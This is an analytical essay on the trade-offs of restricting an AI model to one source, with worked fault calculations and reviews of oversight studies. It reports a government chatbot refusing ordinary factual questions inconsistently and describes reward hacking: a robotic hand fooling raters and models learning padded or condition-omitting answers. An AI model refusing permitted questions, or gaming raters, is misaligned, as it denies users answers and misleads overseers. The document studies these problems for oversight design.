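The America.gov chatbot shows how misleading refusals can be. The day after it had answered questions about the 2020 election, it told some users that it did not provide political commentary. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that it refused to tell him who had won when he asked that morning, but gave a colleague in Arkansas the electoral vote count. It even refused to answer a question about the content of official documents on the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. By the time the article appeared, the chatbot was answering again. The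 government's records had presumably not changed in a day, so users could not tell from the refusals what the source contained.

Nobody outside the government could tell what caused them, because the instructions given to the models are secret. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that there could be innocent reasons. The model may have treated the questions as borderline and gone either way by chance, the two models behind the service may have handled them differently, or some users may have received stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

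A restricted assistant could make its refusals much more informative by giving the reason for each one. If it says "The guidance does not cover this", people know to look elsewhere. If it says "This service does not answer questions of this kind", they know that the source may well contain the answer, and a link to the source's ordinary search page would let them look for it. To test whether the assistant gives the right reason, developers could delete some answers from a copy of the source, then mix questions about the deleted material with questions that their rules forbid.

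## When does easier checking make up for what is lost?

Readers catch more misstatements when they can compare an answer with a passage, but they rarely notice what a source lacks. To weigh these effects against each other, a designer can count the faults that get past the reader. An answer can misstate its source, or it can leave out a material fact. An outdated rule counts as an omission here, because the answer lacks the rule that replaced it. The average number of undetected faults per answer is then

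undetected faults = misstatements × (1 − chance of catching one) + material omissions × (1 − chance of noticing one)

Here is the sum for two assistants, with invented numbers:

| Per 100 answers | Single source | Many sources |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatements | 8 | 25 |
| Chance that the reader catches one | 80% | 50% |
| Misstatements that get through | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Material omissions | 15 | 5 |
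| Chance that the reader notices one | 10% | 10% |
| Omissions that get through | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| **All undetected faults** | **15.1** | **17.0** |

The restricted assistant leaves slightly fewer undetected faults per answer than the unrestricted one, 0.151 against 0.170. It leaves more once it makes more than about 17.1 omissions per 100 answers. The 80% figure is close to the estimate for people who read passages in Irons's experiment, but the other figures have no such basis.

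Easier checking is only part of the reason the single-source assistant wins. If its readers caught only 50% of misstatements, its total would rise to 17.5 and it would lose. Even if readers caught 80%, it would lose with a total of 18.5 if it misstated its source as often as the broad assistant does. This is quite possible, because the evidence that more sources cause more misstatements is mixed.

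If nobody checked the answers, the restricted assistant would have 23 faults and the broad one 30, a larger gap than with checking. Checking removes more faults from the broad assistant's answers because they contain more misstatements to catch.

Better models could therefore weaken the case for the restriction. If both assistants made half as many misstatements, the totals would be 14.3 for the single-source assistant and 10.8 for the broad one. The single-source total would stay higher because a better model cannot add a new law to an old handbook. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain after training to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If readers of the broad assistant caught only 20% of its remaining misstatements, its total would be 14.5, and the two would be about level again.

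### Which numbers matter most?

Changing one number at a time shows how far each would have to move before the two assistants tied:

| Input | Starting value | Value at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per 100 answers, single source | 15 | 17.1 |
| Misstatements per 100 answers, many sources | 25 | 21.2 |
| Chance of catching a misstatement, many sources | 50% | 58% |
| Omissions per 100 answers, many sources | 5 | 2.9 |
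| Chance of catching a misstatement, single source | 80% | 56% |
| Misstatements per 100 answers, single source | 8 | 17.5 |

Whether easier checking makes up for what is lost depends most on what the single source leaves out and how well people cope with the broad answer. It depends much less on how accurately the restricted assistant reads its source, which is what tests like FACTS Grounding measure. A company with a limited testing budget should probably spend it finding out how often its handbook gives an incomplete or outdated answer.

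Omissions also offer the most room for improvement, since they make up 13.5 of the restricted assistant's 15.1 undetected faults. Catching every misstatement would lower that total by only 1.6. If readers noticed half of the omissions instead of a tenth, perhaps because the screen showed the neighbouring sections, the total would fall to 9.1.

### Harm, time and unanswered questions

The comparison so far treats every fault as equally harmful. If an undetected omission does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as an undetected misstatement, the broad assistant is the better choice. Which does more harm depends on the fact omitted or misstated. An employee who loses five days of leave because of an omission is worse off than one who looks for a form on the wrong page of the staff portal because of a misstatement.

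Time and unanswered questions can enter the same calculation if everything is in minutes. If *F* is the number of undetected faults per answer, *t* the minutes spent checking an answer and *u* the share of questions that the assistant declines, then

minutes lost per question = (1 − *u*)(60*F* + *t*) + 20*u*

This example assumes that a reader loses an hour to each undetected fault, spends 20 minutes looking elsewhere when the assistant gives no answer, and takes one minute to check an answer from a single source or four minutes to check one from many. It also assumes that the restricted assistant declines 12% of questions, as GOV.UK Chat did in its pilots, and that the broad one declines 3%. On average, each question then takes 11.3 minutes of the reader's time with the restricted assistant and 14.4 with the broad one.

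Nearly all of that gap comes from quicker checking. If checking took one minute in both cases, the broad assistant's total would be 11.5 minutes. The result also reverses if people who get no answer need more than about 55 minutes to find one, which is plausible if they have to wait for a helpline or a solicitor. It also reverses if omissions do twice as much harm as misstatements. When a fault wastes days instead of an hour, a few minutes of checking hardly matter.

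The calculation leaves out right answers that readers reject. In Irons's experiment, people with passages rejected about one right answer in six. At 20 minutes each, such mistakes would add about two minutes per question for the restricted assistant's users. That would erase most of its time advantage, unless users of the broad assistant made just as many. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected right answers when the passages didn't cover the whole answer, so a longer passage might save time overall, even though it takes longer to read.

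### Which tasks suit a single source?

The restriction works best for looking up a rule in the text that makes the rule. If a student asks how many books she may borrow, the library's regulations determine the answer, and no other document can make a correct report of them wrong. If there were three omissions per 100 answers instead of 15, the restricted assistant would let through only 4.3 faults. Before choosing a source, a designer should ask whether any other text could overrule it. The law can overrule a staff handbook, which is why the carer's leave case goes wrong.

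Limiting the assistant to a single source also works well for extracting data from a paper, because the question is about the paper itself. If a researcher asks how many patients a trial enrolled, other sources add little apart from a published correction. The participants in Irons's experiment checked answers of this kind. But if the researcher then asks whether the drug works, the answer could leave out relevant evidence from any other trial of it.

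Medical and legal advice often depends on exceptions, and omitting one can do great harm. Suppose the restricted assistant omits something material in 30 of every 100 answers and the broad one in 15, and each omission is three times as harmful as a misstatement. With the other numbers unchanged, total harm is 82.6 for the restricted assistant and 53.0 for the broad one, where one undetected misstatement counts as 1.

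However, a wider search finds only exceptions that someone has written down. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on key information in conversation, so an AI system with access only to digital records may lack it and make a poor decision. A wider search also can't supply facts about the reader, such as the other income in LITRG's heating payment question. An assistant limited to one source can safely tell people what a rule is, but it has to ask about their circumstances to apply the rule to them.

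A single source almost always omits the opposing view on a contested question. If two medical bodies disagree about a screening test, an assistant restricted to one of them will give that body's side as the answer. Assistants with broader access also often give only one side when their sources conflict. An assistant can partly fix this by naming the body in its first sentence. It then answers only the question of what that body recommends, which is a simple lookup.

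### When no source settles the matter

Some judgements have no text to check them against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored the proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

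The best model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the other models did no better than chance, although the small number of pairs means each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The researchers themselves found the task hard. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Agreement reached 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement:

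| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Doubt about how far the proposal answers the question behind it | 5% |
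| Other | 19% |

A local check against the proposal could settle the misreadings, and a second source could settle the disagreements about earlier work. But no passage can settle the cases in the first two rows, which make up 44% of the total. For these, a source-bound answer would be easy for the overseer to check but would have little to do with the decision.

The models seem to have made a similar mistake. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. Comparing a proposal with a question on the same page is much easier than predicting whether the research will be useful.

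TASTE has limits as a test of judgement. Its labels are the preferences of a small group of researchers and may be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The people had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The test also didn't vary the number of sources, so it can't show whether a wider search would have helped.

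Models do much better at research when they can see how their choices turn out. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a second model wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. The difficulty in TASTE may therefore come more from judging a plan with no results to learn from than from research itself. Discussion with a well-informed colleague helps an overseer in that position more than a citation does.

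### Helping a user and training a model

A check that is good enough for a user can be too weak for training. A user who misses an omission makes one bad decision and may discover the omission later, for example when a manager refuses their leave request. The company can then correct the handbook for everyone. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later results expose errors that reviewers missed. But a rater who scores answers for training usually doesn't learn how the advice turned out.

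Rating errors also shape later answers. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but mistakes that raters share do not. If raters even slightly prefer answers that leave out an unwelcome condition, training teaches the assistant to leave such conditions out, even if every rater carefully checks the quoted passage.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a robotic hand that people trained to grasp an object by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the image this looked the same as reaching for it. A rater who sees only section 7.4 has a similarly partial view, and more time would not necessarily help. The same paper cites research in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in summaries even with no time limit.

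Help from an AI system can make people's ratings worse where mistakes matter most. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Majority-style votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help. They were right 61.7% of the time when people saw three suggested answers from a Claude model, each with a short justification, so the help seemed to make little difference.

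But on the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When a Gemini model instead helped by splitting the task into parts and filling in most of them, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A user who wants more right answers overall might reasonably accept this second kind of help, but a developer who wants ratings that correct the model's mistakes should not, because people catch far fewer of those mistakes with it.

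Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. Their raters also saw suggestions rather than cited passages, so the results are only indirect evidence about source-bound answers. Still, the results show why a developer should measure raters' accuracy separately on the answers that the model got wrong.

Whether training produces omissions also depends on what else the reward measures. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models rewarded for making few errors often learned to give very short or uninformative answers. Adding a reward for making as many claims as the original model restored some detail but lowered accuracy.

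But answers can become more accurate without losing detail. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for accuracy alone raised the share of correct facts by 24.7 percentage points and also made the answers more detailed. Some of the added facts were less relevant, though, and the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Shah and colleagues describe a related bias: reward models give higher scores to longer responses, perhaps partly because tired raters treat length as a sign of quality. A model can therefore learn to add true but useless details while still leaving out an important condition.

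Rewarding completeness directly can cause the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models rewarded for covering the points on a checklist. Their answers became more complete, but also wordier, with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, they won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's answers. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct, the answers won 68.0% and covered about as many points as before.

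A company could use the same approach with a handbook. Someone who knows the handbook would list the conditions attached to each rule, and the reward would depend on how many of those conditions an answer included and how many false or needless statements it made. Writing such a list is practical for one handbook but much harder for the whole web. The answer of five days would still get full marks on a checklist drawn only from the handbook, because the new law would not be on it.

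### Designs in between

A designer doesn't have to choose between one source and an unrestricted search. Each of these compromises changes a different part of the calculation:

| Design | Main gain | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad answer with one source per claim | Fewer omissions than a single source, with local checks | Nobody vouches for the whole collection | Indirect: Khan and Bhuyan studied whether such citations were faithful, not whether readers caught errors |
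| A source-bound answer, then a search for contrary evidence | Readers notice more omissions | False alarms | Indirect: Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts between documents |
| Two assistants quoting from opposed sources | Readers see that there is a disagreement | Readers must decide who is right | Indirect: most debate experiments used one shared text |
| Passages without a verdict | No AI conclusion to over-rely on | Readers do more of the work | Direct tests with people by Irons and by Jain, though not with several sources against one |
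| A wider search only when the source has no answer | Fewer unanswered questions | No help with outdated rules | Indirect: *chatClimate* let a model add its own knowledge to a source |

With one source per claim, the employee could get three short sentences: the handbook gives five days, the law gives ten, and a clause of the law provides that it overrides employers' rules. She could check each sentence against one passage and reach the right answer. If this design has as many omissions and misstatements as the broad assistant in the invented example, it beats the single source once readers catch 58% of the misstatements instead of 50%. Splitting the citations might raise the catch rate that much. It would help less with conclusions that depend on several sources at once, and the employee still couldn't tell whether the search had missed an exemption.

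A separate search for contrary evidence is meant to reduce the largest number in the calculation, the 13.5 omissions that go unnoticed. The assistant still gives the easily checked answer from the handbook, but adds a clearly separate note when an outside source contradicts it. If the note helped readers notice half of all omissions, the total would fall to 9.1, and the design would still do better than the handbook alone as long as the notes added fewer than six undetected mistakes per 100 answers.

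False alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose an outside source contradicts 5% of the answers, and the search finds 60% of these but also flags 10% of the sound answers. Only 24% of the alarms would be real, and staff might soon ignore them. The assistant should therefore have to quote the contradicting passage, so that readers can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. Shah and colleagues propose a similar approach for a contract of several thousand pages, in which a second AI system looks for a flaw and a person judges only the few lines it picks out. A valid objection shows that the contract has a problem, but the contract may still be flawed if the system finds none.

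Two assistants with opposed sources make most sense for contested questions, where one might quote the employer's handbook and the other a trade union's factsheet. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a broader proposal called Evaluative AI, in which a system presents evidence for and against each possible conclusion and recommends none of them. Someone still has to choose sources that disagree on the points that matter, and both assistants may overlook the same fact if they run on the same model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared training makes AI systems' errors more alike, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it appears. In Jain's test, opposing arguments reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate.

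Showing passages without a verdict has the best experimental support, but it suits some questions better than others. The sentence from section 7.4 fully answers a question about the number of days. When a question combines several rules, readers have to draw the conclusion themselves and can make mistakes, which should be counted along with the assistant's. If the search software misses section 7.5, the passages can also omit as much as an answer would.

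The easiest compromise to add to an existing product is to search more widely only when the source has no answer. In the earlier example, the restricted assistant declined 12% of questions, and the person lost 20 minutes each time. A broad answer takes 14.2 minutes, including checking and the time lost to undetected faults, so the change would save about 40 seconds per question on average. It would not help the employee in the carer's leave case, because the handbook gives an answer and the wider search would never start. The kind of question would be a better trigger. The assistant could search outside the handbook whenever an answer concerns a legal entitlement, even if the handbook seems clear.
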